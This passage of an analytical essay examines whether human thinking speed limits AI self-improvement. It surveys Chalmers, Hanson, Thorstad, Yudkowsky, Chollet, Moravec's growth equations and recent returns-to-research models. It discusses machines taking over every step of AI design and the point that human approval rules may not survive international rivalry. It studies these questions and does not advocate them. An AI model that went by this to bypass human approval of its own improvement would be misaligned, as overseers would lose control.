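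A defender of the human speed limit can reply that the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for decades, a regularity called Moore's law. The doubling time would stay steady like this if people who think at a constant speed ran the process and each round multiplied the number by a similar factor. Under this weaker version of the limit, machines can become enormously better, but their growth can be only exponential, not hyperbolic.

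The weaker version fits the history of chips, but so do other explanations. Chip companies kept hiring more engineers and giving them better tools. In the 1998 exchange, the economist Robin Hanson said that computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems had also become harder. The steady pace may therefore have come from a rough balance between growing effort and growing difficulty. If machines began to supply most of the effort, that balance could change even if people still thought at the same speed.

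A better defense of the argument is that larger steps take people longer to check. If a person has to understand a change before approving it, a change ten times as large may take ten times as long to check, so taking bigger steps would not get around the limit. This is plausible for a reviewer who has to read every line of a program, but sometimes a person can confirm a very large result with very little work.

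### A proof and a drug trial

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but it is so long and relies on so much other mathematics that very few people can check all of it. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete version that a computer can check. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher.

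People had little influence on the pace because a program can check each step of such a proof by fixed rules. An agent can therefore find out whether its work is correct without asking anyone. The proof also breaks down into many smaller results that different agents can work on at the same time. Nobody has to read the whole proof to trust it, but a person has to make sure that the computer's version of the theorem means the same as Fermat's and that the checking program is sound. Neither job takes much longer for a longer proof. People did set the pace at an earlier stage, since mathematicians took more than 350 years to find the proof that the agents had to work from.

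Checking a new drug can take years, even when AI helped find it. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest set of tests before a company asks regulators to approve a drug. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026), the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

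Faster thinking cannot shorten the wait for a drug's long-term effects. Treating more patients at once makes the result more certain, but each patient's body still changes at its own pace. Clinical trials are Narayanan's main example of a bottleneck that computing cannot remove, and he says they often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. An AI that designed a perfect drug in one second would face the same wait, unless regulators came to accept other evidence, such as a simulation good enough to replace the patients.

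The trial is a strong example of how slowly AI may change medicine, but it is weak evidence that human thinking speed limits how fast machines can improve. The delay comes from patients' bodies, and the trial improves a treatment rather than a machine.

In AI research, a computer can check some results quickly, such as whether new training code runs faster. Other results take longer to judge. To find out whether a model gives people good career advice, somebody has to wait and see how their careers turn out. A training run can also take weeks, but that time depends on the supply of computers, not on how fast people think. The argument for a human speed limit is therefore most convincing for abilities that people can judge only by living and working with a machine. Narayanan himself accepts that recursive self-improvement could soon make AI systems much faster and more efficient, because a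 computer can measure those qualities.

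## The argument that self-improving machines escape the human limit

Machines that designed their own successors would not have to wait for people to think. Good's case for an intelligence explosion relies on this, but he put it in a few sentences and left out most of the steps. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied them. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues as follows:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
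2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will soon be superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

Chalmers calls the three premises equivalence, extension and amplification, and adds "absent defeaters" to each. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. He keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be almost empty if a defeater could be anything that prevents superintelligence.

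Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so even slow improvement would fit his conclusion. To argue that fast improvement is likely, he adds that the later machines will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

The equivalence premise is the least disputed, because the critics discussed below accept it or grant it for the sake of argument. Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can refine that method to produce a genius. Copying a brain in software has the same weakness, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects other methods to be easier to extend. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can train a system for longer or find a better way to train it. Today's AI systems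 are built by training, so the premise seems fairly likely to hold for them.

Max More disagreed in the 1998 exchange about Vinge's ideas. He wrote that people already have human-level intelligence and haven't managed to raise it, and he asked why human-level machines should do better. One answer is that software is much easier to work on than a brain. An engineer can change a program, run the new version next to the old one and keep whichever does better.

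To support the amplification premise, Chalmers imagines a chain in which the first machine to exceed its makers creates a second, which exceeds the first by at least as much, and so on until one is superintelligent. Each step depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the chain. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never passes about 21%.

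These sums assume that intelligence can be measured on a scale where "10% more" means something. Chalmers accepts that people may doubt this, and shows that the argument works without this assumption. It can use any ability that, when increased, makes a system better at creating systems with that ability, and programming may be an example. Other abilities would then grow only if they were correlated with programming, so a machine that became a vastly better programmer might not become any better at making peace.

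### The premise that removes people

In Chalmers's chain, each machine creates the next by itself, but the proportionality thesis does not guarantee this. A machine could be a far better designer than any person and still need people to run its laboratory or judge its results. Each link in the chain would then take at least as long as that human work. The argument therefore escapes the human speed limit only if machines can replace people in every step of designing machines, a premise that Chalmers builds into his definition of the chain and does not defend separately.

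Loosemore and Goertzel date the start of the explosion from the day a machine is qualified enough to work at an AI laboratory, and they require it to understand its own design. Chalmers points out that such a machine could be well below human level in other respects. A system that was poor at conversation and cooking could still start the chain of improvements if it could design a better system.

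Vinge (1993) also described what would happen if this premise were false and nobody could automate the design work. He wrote that hardware would eventually stop improving, because the next improvement would need more design work than people could do. The world would have very powerful computers and perhaps a golden age, but no runaway growth.

If a law required a person to approve every new design, and the machines could do without that person, the law would be a defeater in Chalmers's argument, because the machines would have the ability to continue but not the permission. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are of this kind, with people or machines choosing not to go on or preventing others from doing so. Narayanan's wish to keep people involved is therefore compatible with Chalmers's argument, since he is asking people to create a defeater.

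Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent such AI. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. This was only a conversation, but it shows why a defeater that depends on one country or company may not last.

### Why Vinge expected speed

Vinge explained why he expected rapid progress by drawing a comparison with evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. If the climate turns cold, a species may grow thicker fur over many generations, as animals with thin fur die and the others breed. A person who feels cold can imagine wearing a fur, see that it would help, and make a coat. Vinge described this as running a simulation in the head, and thought it let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection.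 He expected machines that ran such simulations much faster still to outpace people in the same way.

The comparison is a good reason to think a new kind of designer can change the pace of improvement enormously. But a simulation saves time only if it is accurate. The person in the cold already knows that fur is warm, while a researcher often can't tell whether a new training method works without trying it.

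Minds also did more than speed up natural selection. As Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, points out, no animal has steel bones or wheels, because no series of small, useful evolutionary steps leads to them. Engineers don't need such steps, because they can plan ahead. A machine that only thought as people do, but faster, would have no such advantage over them.

### Fast dogs and fast societies

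Vinge did not think speed was enough. He asked readers to imagine speeding up a dog's mind enormously, and doubted that "a thousand years of doggy living" would produce any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would pass in less than nine hours. More agreed, and added that a very fast dog still couldn't play chess or solve a differential equation.

Unlike dogs' minds, human minds can get a long way if they have enough time and can build on earlier work. People with much the same brains as ours went from stone tools to computers. Loosemore and Goertzel imagine scientists that work a thousand times faster than people and go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. As the dog example shows, speed can't make a mind capable of AI research, but it lets a mind that is already capable get results sooner, and one of those results might be a cleverer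 mind.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level. He notes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

Hutter then imagines a society of intelligent programs that live in a simulated world. Suppose its owners add computers until the inhabitants and their surroundings all run a thousand times faster. A kettle that took three minutes to boil before would still take three minutes by every clock in the simulation. The inhabitants could discover the change only by looking out at our world, where people would seem to have become a thousand times slower but no less intelligent.

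People outside would see the simulated society speed up until they could no longer follow it. They could record events and replay them slowly, but one day of recording would contain almost three years of events, and eventually their equipment would not keep up either. Hutter thinks the society might end up looking like random noise, because maximally compressed data looks random to anyone who cannot decode it. He concludes that an intelligence explosion could happen without anybody observing one, since the insiders would feel no different and the outsiders would no longer be able to make sense of what they saw.

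The result changes if the inhabitants get faster but their surroundings do not. They then have more time to think about each observation, but they wait longer, by their own clocks, for the next one. Hutter expects their decisions to improve, up to a limit that depends on how much anyone can learn from so little information. AI researchers who think very fast but wait for experiments that run at ordinary speed would be in this position. If the owners use the extra computers to add inhabitants instead, nobody thinks faster, though a larger society may produce more inventions per year.

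A speed explosion would be enough to break the human speed limit. Designers no smarter than people but a thousand times faster could improve machines faster than people can. For an intelligence explosion, the designers must also find ways to make minds better as well as faster.

Chalmers gives an example that combines gains in speed and intelligence. Each machine needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. In calendar time the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, as in Solomonoff's model. After ten generations, or just under four years, the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. Chalmers expects the laws of physics to stop the process at some point, but perhaps only after both speed and intelligence are far beyond human levels.

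### When improvements get harder

Robin Hanson objected in 1998 that the argument treats every improvement as equally hard. He described an engineer that redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, then uses its greater intelligence to do the same again a little sooner. If the first step takes a week and each later one takes 1% less time than the one before, the engineer could complete infinitely many steps in about two years. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Hanson wrote that schools teach the most valuable ideas early and that each further year adds less. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate.

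Hanson also argued that a gain in intelligence or speed is a one-time gain. It makes some kinds of production cheaper, so the world's output jumps but need not grow any faster afterwards. This is convincing for a machine that makes shoes. But if research itself becomes faster, later improvements also arrive sooner, unless they become harder by as much. So this objection depends on his other one.

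Hanson allows for very fast growth. Hutter quotes Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it began, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. In later work, Hanson argued that if superhuman machines caused a similar jump, their economy might double every month or even every week. That would be far too fast for people to manage step by step, but growth within each new period could still be exponential.

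Chalmers considers shrinking returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind. He replies with the example of Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped invent the computer. Chalmers suggests that Turing was only a little better than an average person at designing machines, but that this difference allowed him to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. If so, a small increase in ability can bring a very large increase in results.

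In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) finds this far too weak. He points out that Turing worked when computing was new and easy discoveries remained. One good result from that time shows that returns can be high, but not that they will stay high through a long series of improvements, as the amplification premise requires. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so the example doesn't connect intelligence with design ability. Thorstad is right on both points.

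Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip researchers kept Moore's law going even though their productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. He argues that machines would face the same problem, because discoveries get harder to make no matter who does the research.

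But chip companies made up for the fall in productivity by spending far more on research, and AI systems might make up for a similar fall by running more copies of themselves or working faster. Thorstad's figures therefore do not show that growth must slow down, though they do mean that a defender of the explosion has to explain why the supply of research will grow faster than its difficulty.

Thorstad also argues that machine intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. But performance in chess and Go was measured by Elo rating, and as Ord notes, linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of winning. The best chips had 33 million times as many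 transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and Thorstad is more convincing when he asks what it would mean to say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. People who predict a thousandfold increase in intelligence should be able to say how they would measure it.

Nick Bostrom tried to support the growth premise with a formula: intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of making an improvement. If design effort rises in proportion to intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that improvements become easier as the machine becomes more intelligent. His evidence was that computers had doubled in capacity about every 18 months while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad (2022) objects, in a working-paper version of the article, that the effort had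 grown enormously and that the doubling was in hardware, not intelligence. Without that evidence, Bostrom has only assumed that growth would be hyperbolic.

Even if growth accelerates for a while, the acceleration may not last. Thorstad's example is a 1960 model of world population that fitted a hyperbola to the rapid growth of its time and implied an infinite population by 2026. The world population is now a little over eight billion.

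There may also be a ceiling on intelligence. Hutter points out that noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, so no opponent can beat a player who knows it, however intelligent or fast the opponent is. He doubts that people are close to such a limit in the real world, which is much richer than a game. Chalmers agrees, because it would be surprising if evolution had reached the highest possible intelligence just when it produced us.

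Thorstad thinks the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", though he admits that others may disagree, and many AI researchers do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their views on a weaker claim, that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The typical respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at 41–60%, as in earlier rounds of the survey since 2016. These are opinions about a possible future, given before AI systems did much research, but they make it hard to treat the question as settled.

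### Who designs AI, a mind or a civilization?

François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found.

Chollet mainly argued that a whole civilization designs AI, using books, computers, mathematics and the work of countless people over a very long time. Since no person could build a human-level AI alone, he saw no reason why one AI should be able to build a better AI alone. He also held that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in AI design. Like Vinding's point about chips and energy, this claim counts against the idea that human thinking speed limits how fast machines improve, as well as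 against an explosion.

Yudkowsky thought the claim about brains was plainly wrong. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. They would often have to wait for experiments, so progress might speed up only fiftyfold, but he found it incredible that it would not speed up at all. He guessed that computers a thousand times faster would make ordinary researchers at most five times as productive. He made up these numbers as illustrations, and the shortage of computing power at AI companies may now be more serious than he assumed. Still, it's hard to see how research could go no faster if researchers had a thousand times as long to think.

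Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, against the idea that only a civilization can make such progress. The program started with none of the knowledge of the game that people had built up over many generations, played against itself for three days, and became much better than any human player. He also cited a chess game in which the world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who planned their moves together online. A large group of brains can be much less effective than its size suggests, because its members must communicate through slow human language.

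AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that one system can overtake a civilization at a particular task. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because Go has fixed rules and a program can immediately check who won. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect a sharp difference between Go and more general problems. One reason is that much of AI research has no such quick test. Where quick tests exist, as in formal mathematics, AI systems have since improved very quickly.

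Chollet also pointed out that feedback loops are common. An army that conquers land can use it to support a larger army, and factory robots can make better factory robots. Science has a similar loop, but he said science had progressed at a roughly constant pace. Yudkowsky agreed about recent science and blamed bad institutions, but replied that the world economy has grown exponentially, which could not happen if bottlenecks always stopped such loops. That is a good answer to the claim that growth can only be linear, but it is poor evidence for an explosion, because ordinary economic growth takes decades to double output and involves a great many people.

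Yudkowsky had a more general reply to arguments that nothing could be much more intelligent than a person. He wrote that anyone who makes such an argument should check whether it would also prove that people can't be much more intelligent than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their bodies, their surroundings and one another, as people do, but people still became far more intelligent. Evolution took millions of years to produce that difference, so the comparison is more useful for judging how far intelligence can go than how quickly.

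### Other bottlenecks

Loosemore and Goertzel were answering a list of possible bottlenecks by the futurist Anders Sandberg. Besides slow experiments, the list included a lack of investment, software too complicated to improve, a shortage of hardware, and limits on how fast machines can exchange information. They asked whether any of these would stop machines between human level and roughly a thousand times that level, and did not try to show that growth could continue forever.

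They were not worried about money, because they expected rivalry between countries. If the software proved too complicated to improve, a machine could leave it alone and move to faster hardware. If the first machine needed a supercomputer, there would be few copies at first, but those copies could help design cheaper computers. Machines could avoid many communication delays by dividing the research into separate problems. The speed of light would still leave plenty of room for improvement, since signals in the brain travel so slowly that a similar system made of silicon and copper might run a thousand times faster.

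Several of these answers rely on faster hardware, so they support a speed explosion better than an intelligence explosion. They also assume that machines can get this hardware, which requires someone to build factories and make the chips. Faster parts also don't always make a machine think faster. Language models, for example, write much more slowly than their chips run.

Loosemore and Goertzel also used a loose definition of an explosion. They would accept a climb to a thousand times human level that took a century, which is one doubling every ten years. Human engineers doubled transistor numbers much faster than that for decades. So their answers could all be correct, and machines might still improve no faster than they do with people in charge.

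### If the premises are true

If machines could do every step of designing machines, and nobody stopped them, human thinking speed would no longer limit how fast machines change, though experiments, computing power and factories still might. The human limit would no longer apply even if the machines never became much more intelligent than people.

An intelligence explosion would not follow automatically. Suppose a team of people needs a year to double some measure of AI capability, and each further doubling takes twice as much work as the last. Machines replace the team and work 52 times as fast, so they finish the first doubling in a week. If they never get better at research, the next doublings take two, four, eight weeks and so on. After 63 weeks they have made six doublings, and AI is 64 times as capable by this measure. The seventh doubling takes 64 weeks, longer than the people needed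 for the first.

The machines in this example escape the human speed limit on the first day, but their progress slows from then on. It would speed up only if each improvement increased the machines' research output by more than it increased the work needed for the next one.

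## The equations for growth with and without people

A few lines of calculus can show under what condition self-improving machines keep speeding up, and what changes when people keep working alongside them. One of the simplest versions is in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), a note of about a page on the speed of computers. It leaves out money, factories and most other practical matters to isolate the feedback loop.

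### Moravec's three cases

Moravec uses W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers. He assumes that each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor:

V = exp(W)

Here exp(W) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power W, so adding 0.69 to W doubles the speed. Moravec chooses his units so that all other constants disappear.

In the first case, people do all the research. A roughly constant number of them work at a steady pace, so knowledge grows at a constant rate:

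dW/dt = 1, which gives W = t and V = exp(t)

Under the weaker version of the human speed limit, speed doubles at regular intervals, as in Moore's law. Each doubling takes 0.69 units of time, so if a doubling takes two years, one unit is about 2.9 years.

If computers do all the research instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

dW/dt = V = exp(W)

To solve this, collect the terms in W on one side:

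exp(−W) dW = dt

Integrating both sides gives −exp(−W) = t, for a suitable choice of when to start the clock. It follows that

W = ln(−1/t) and V = −1/t

Time runs from negative numbers up to zero. Speed is 1 at t = −1, 10 at t = −0.1 and 1,000 at t = −0.001, and the formula reaches infinity at t = 0.

Moravec thought it most realistic that people would keep working at their steady pace while computers gradually overtook them:

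dW/dt = 1 + V

The 1 is the people's contribution and V is the computers'. Since V = exp(W), speed grows at the rate dV/dt = V(1 + V), and the solution is

V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1)

The table compares the three cases. The second column assumes that people alone would double computer speed every two years.

| t | Time left before infinity | V, people alone | V, machines alone | V, both together | Growth rate of both together, compared with people alone |
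|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 14.4 years | 0.0067 | 0.2 | 0.0068 | 1.007 times |
| −1 | 2.9 years | 0.37 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.6 times |
| −0.1 | 3.5 months | 0.90 | 10 | 9.5 | 10.5 times |
| −0.01 | 10.5 days | 0.99 | 100 | 99.5 | 100.5 times |

Fourteen years before the formula goes to infinity, at t = −5, computers speed up less than 1% faster than they would with people alone, a difference too small to detect in real data. The machines' share of the research is V/(1 + V), which equals exp(t), so it doubles every two years. It is also under 1% at t = −5, and it reaches 50% with two years left. A long record of steady, human-paced progress is therefore not evidence for or against this model, because the model predicts almost the same record that people alone would produce.

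This equation adds the contributions of people and machines, so people never hold the machines back. If people stopped working, the sum would lose only the 1 that represents their contribution. Someone who believes human thinking speed limits machine improvement would object to adding the two, arguing that the machines' work counts for little until people have done their part.

### How much is knowledge worth?

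Moravec called the assumption V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of inventions that multiply one another's effects. A better sorting method might halve the calculation a task needs, a better processor layout might get twice the work from the same circuits, and a new kind of circuit might take up half the space. Together these would make a computer eight times as powerful. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing store of knowledge may take more computing power.

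He therefore tried weaker assumptions. If speed is proportional to knowledge, V = W, the equation with people included becomes dW/dt = 1 + W. Starting from W = 0, this gives W = exp(t) − 1, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Moravec then supposed that both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power is therefore V = W², and the equation becomes dW/dt = 1 + W². Its solution is W = tan(t), which reaches infinity at t = π/2, or about 1.57.

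These two curves look alike for a long time. At t = 1 the exponential curve is slightly ahead, at 1.72 against 1.56. By t = 1.5 the exponential curve has reached only 3.5, while the other is at 14.1 and about to go to infinity. An observer could not tell from early data which curve a real process was following.

The threshold surprised Moravec, who had expected everything between V = W and V = W² to be tame. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, located it more exactly. He wrote the power as (n + 1)/n, which is always a little above 1, and started from x = 1:

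dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), which gives x = (n/(n − t))^n

This reaches infinity at t = n, so a power closer to 1 only delays the infinity. If the first doubling takes two years and the power is 1.01, the infinity is about 290 years away, and each doubling takes only 0.7% less time than the one before.

Moravec also found growth that beats every exponential but never becomes infinite. An example is

dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), which gives x = exp(exp(t) − 1)

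This is double-exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. If you square the bracket, the infinity comes back.

In a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued for an equation of this second kind. Ord recounts that Kurzweil preferred growth proportional to A ln A, where A measures capability. This equation follows, for example, if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A. Kurzweil thought that double-exponential growth was already visible in long-run data. He also liked that the equation avoided an infinity, because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

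Kurzweil is right that a finite world cannot contain infinite knowledge, so a hyperbola must eventually fail. It can still fit real progress for a while, though, and an equation that stays finite can be wrong from the beginning. The choice between the two equations should depend on how much researchers gain from working in a larger community.

### Yudkowsky's series

The same idea can be shown without calculus if researchers run on the computers they improve. On a mailing list in November 1996, Hanson raised an early form of his objection that improvements may get harder. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied that computer power doubles every two years, so for such researchers it would double every two years of their own time. After the first doubling they would think twice as fast, so their next two years of work would take one calendar year. Infinitely many doublings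 would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years, as in Solomonoff's model.

Yudkowsky, then seventeen, wrote that this could outpace the difficulty of any task, however that difficulty grew. That does not follow, because the series assumes that every doubling needs the same two years of research. If each doubling needed twice as much research as the last, every one would take two calendar years and growth would be only exponential. If each needed more than twice as much, each doubling would take longer than the one before.

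But difficulty has to grow very fast to have this effect. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold fall in chip researchers' productivity, which gives an idea of the real rate. The fall was spread over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed roughly 14% more research than the last. If researchers became twice as fast each time, each doubling would still take 57% as long as the one before, and the whole series would add up to about 4.7 years instead of 4.

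The sum is much more sensitive to the assumption that everything in chipmaking speeds up along with the researchers. If factory work or human approval always took the same time, the series would not converge. In a 2008 blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky therefore assumed that the researchers also had robotic hands and sensors that improved at the same pace. He said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic".

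The post used the scenario to distinguish better tools from better workers. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, chips might double in capacity every 17 months instead of every 18. But if the engineers themselves ran on chips, and those chips improved by six doublings, they would work 64 times as fast. A commenter objected that nobody could design a modern chip on ten-year-old machines, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel could buy more of the old machines. Even if he underestimated how much better computers would help Intel, the distinction is sound, because faster computers speed up only the part of a human engineer's job that computers do, while engineers who run on chips do the whole job faster.

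His equation is Moravec's machines-only case, with the researchers' own experienced time in place of knowledge. It can also represent a setback. If a technical obstacle to chip progress took ten years of research to overcome, researchers running 64 times faster than people would get past it in about eight weeks. Hanson replied in the comments that several kinds of growth can encourage one another without accelerating, and that the model left out things even the simplest growth models include.

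Yudkowsky's next version of the series, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), starts at 18 months and totals 36. He treated it as a qualitative hint and wrote that one might not believe it as a quantitative estimate. He still expected research to go substantially faster if researchers could use its results to speed up their own thinking. But he no longer thought that Moore's law would matter much, because instead of waiting for new chip factories, a self-improving AI could improve its algorithms or move to more existing hardware.

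### The returns to research

More recent models cover this possibility, in which software improves while the hardware stays the same. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a detailed model of what would happen once AI systems could do all AI research without people.

Their toy model begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers take three months to write the next six papers, and then four researchers take four and a half months to write the next 18. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so the growth rate falls toward zero.

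Now suppose that each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, so the second needs three papers instead of six. The second doubling takes a month and a half and the third about five weeks. In the formula, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Improvements get harder in both examples, but in this one the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

The returns to research are the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Returns above 1 make progress accelerate, returns of exactly 1 make it exponential, and returns below 1 make it slow down. Returns are about 0.6 in the first example and 1.7 in the second.

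Researchers can estimate the returns before machines take over by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For image recognition, Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.4 from Epoch AI, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other areas run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

Forethought adjusts for factors these figures leave out. Techniques that improve a model after its main training might raise the returns by up to a factor of two, and new abilities might do so again, so its best guess is 1 to 4. But past improvements came while researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments, so Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. The table shows how much software growth varies over such ranges.

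| Returns to research | Where the figure comes from | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the 10th doubling, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Forethought's low guess for fixed hardware | 2 times | 43 years |
| 0.8 | Low estimate for image recognition | 1.19 times | 4.8 months |
| 1 | The threshold | the same | 1 month |
| 1.4 | Central estimate for image recognition | 0.82 times | 5 days |
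| 2 | Forethought's high guess for fixed hardware | 0.71 times | 32 hours |
| 2.4 | High estimate for image recognition | 0.67 times | 19 hours |

Forethought concludes that an explosion is at least fairly likely but that nobody can be confident either way. Its numbers support the caution more clearly than the lean towards an explosion, because the adjustments are rough judgments and the final range includes the threshold.

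Later estimates have not settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of the returns lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the returns stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Prominent AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper with Eth and Davidson, so it is not a wholly independent assessment. The paper describes the evidence as limited and its models as highly simplified.

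A lower figure follows from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which mainly considers how much computing power a finished model needs to do a given task. This kind of efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency for every 1.23 doublings of staff, or returns of about 1.08. Each doubling would then take only about 5% less time than the last, and a small error in either growth rate could put the returns below 1. The answer may also change if research needs computing power as a second input, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows.

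With returns below 1, progress would slow over time, but human thinking speed still would not limit it. Forethought gives an example with returns of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 32 times as good in ten months. Forethought guesses that AI might still improve about as much in the first year as it does in a year now, with hardware and spending growing. Returns above 1 could not last forever, because returns must fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware can physically do.

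### Fading, exponential and explosive growth

Ord explains where the threshold comes from with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, which makes twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

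If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, for example, and the number of human researchers is constant, A grows at a rate proportional to A^0.5, which is slower than exponential growth. On this account, people have achieved exponential progress only because the number of researchers has also grown exponentially.

If AI systems do the research, the number of researchers depends on A itself. A fixed stock of computers, C, can run C × A researchers, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many. Putting L = CA into the equation gives

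dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With the same numbers, the power rises from 0.5 to 1.3, and growth becomes hyperbolic. Ideas are just as hard to find as before, but each one now adds to the research workforce. The power is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, or equivalently, whenever the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1 (here they are 1.6).

Ord points out that such equations describe an explosion in the amount of AI labor, not in intelligence, because each AI doing research stays as clever as before. He regards the equations as a lower bound, since the AIs could also try to make themselves smarter.

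He also gives a general test for whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time. If A grows at the rate f(A), each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). If the sum of these times over all gains from the starting level onwards is finite, A reaches infinity after that amount of time. The table applies the test to several equations.

| dA/dt is proportional to | How A grows | Infinite at a finite date? |
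|---|---|---|
| a constant | in a straight line | No |
| √A | with the square of time | No |
| A | exponentially | No |
| A ln A | double-exponentially | No |
| A (ln A)² | faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
| A^1.001 | hyperbolically, with a distant date | Yes |
| A² | hyperbolically | Yes |

Only a narrow range of equations produces growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. The range becomes much wider once Ord takes into account that AI systems improve in separate steps. Suppose A starts at 1 and each trip round the feedback loop adds A² to it. If every trip takes a year, A grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 after four years, which is still finite. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year.

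Ord proves that growth in steps reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when the steps take a finite total time and their gains add up to an infinite amount. Both conditions are necessary, so if the nth step takes 1/n years, A never reaches infinity, even if each step multiplies it by 2^A. If the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 years, a gain of only 1/n per step is enough.

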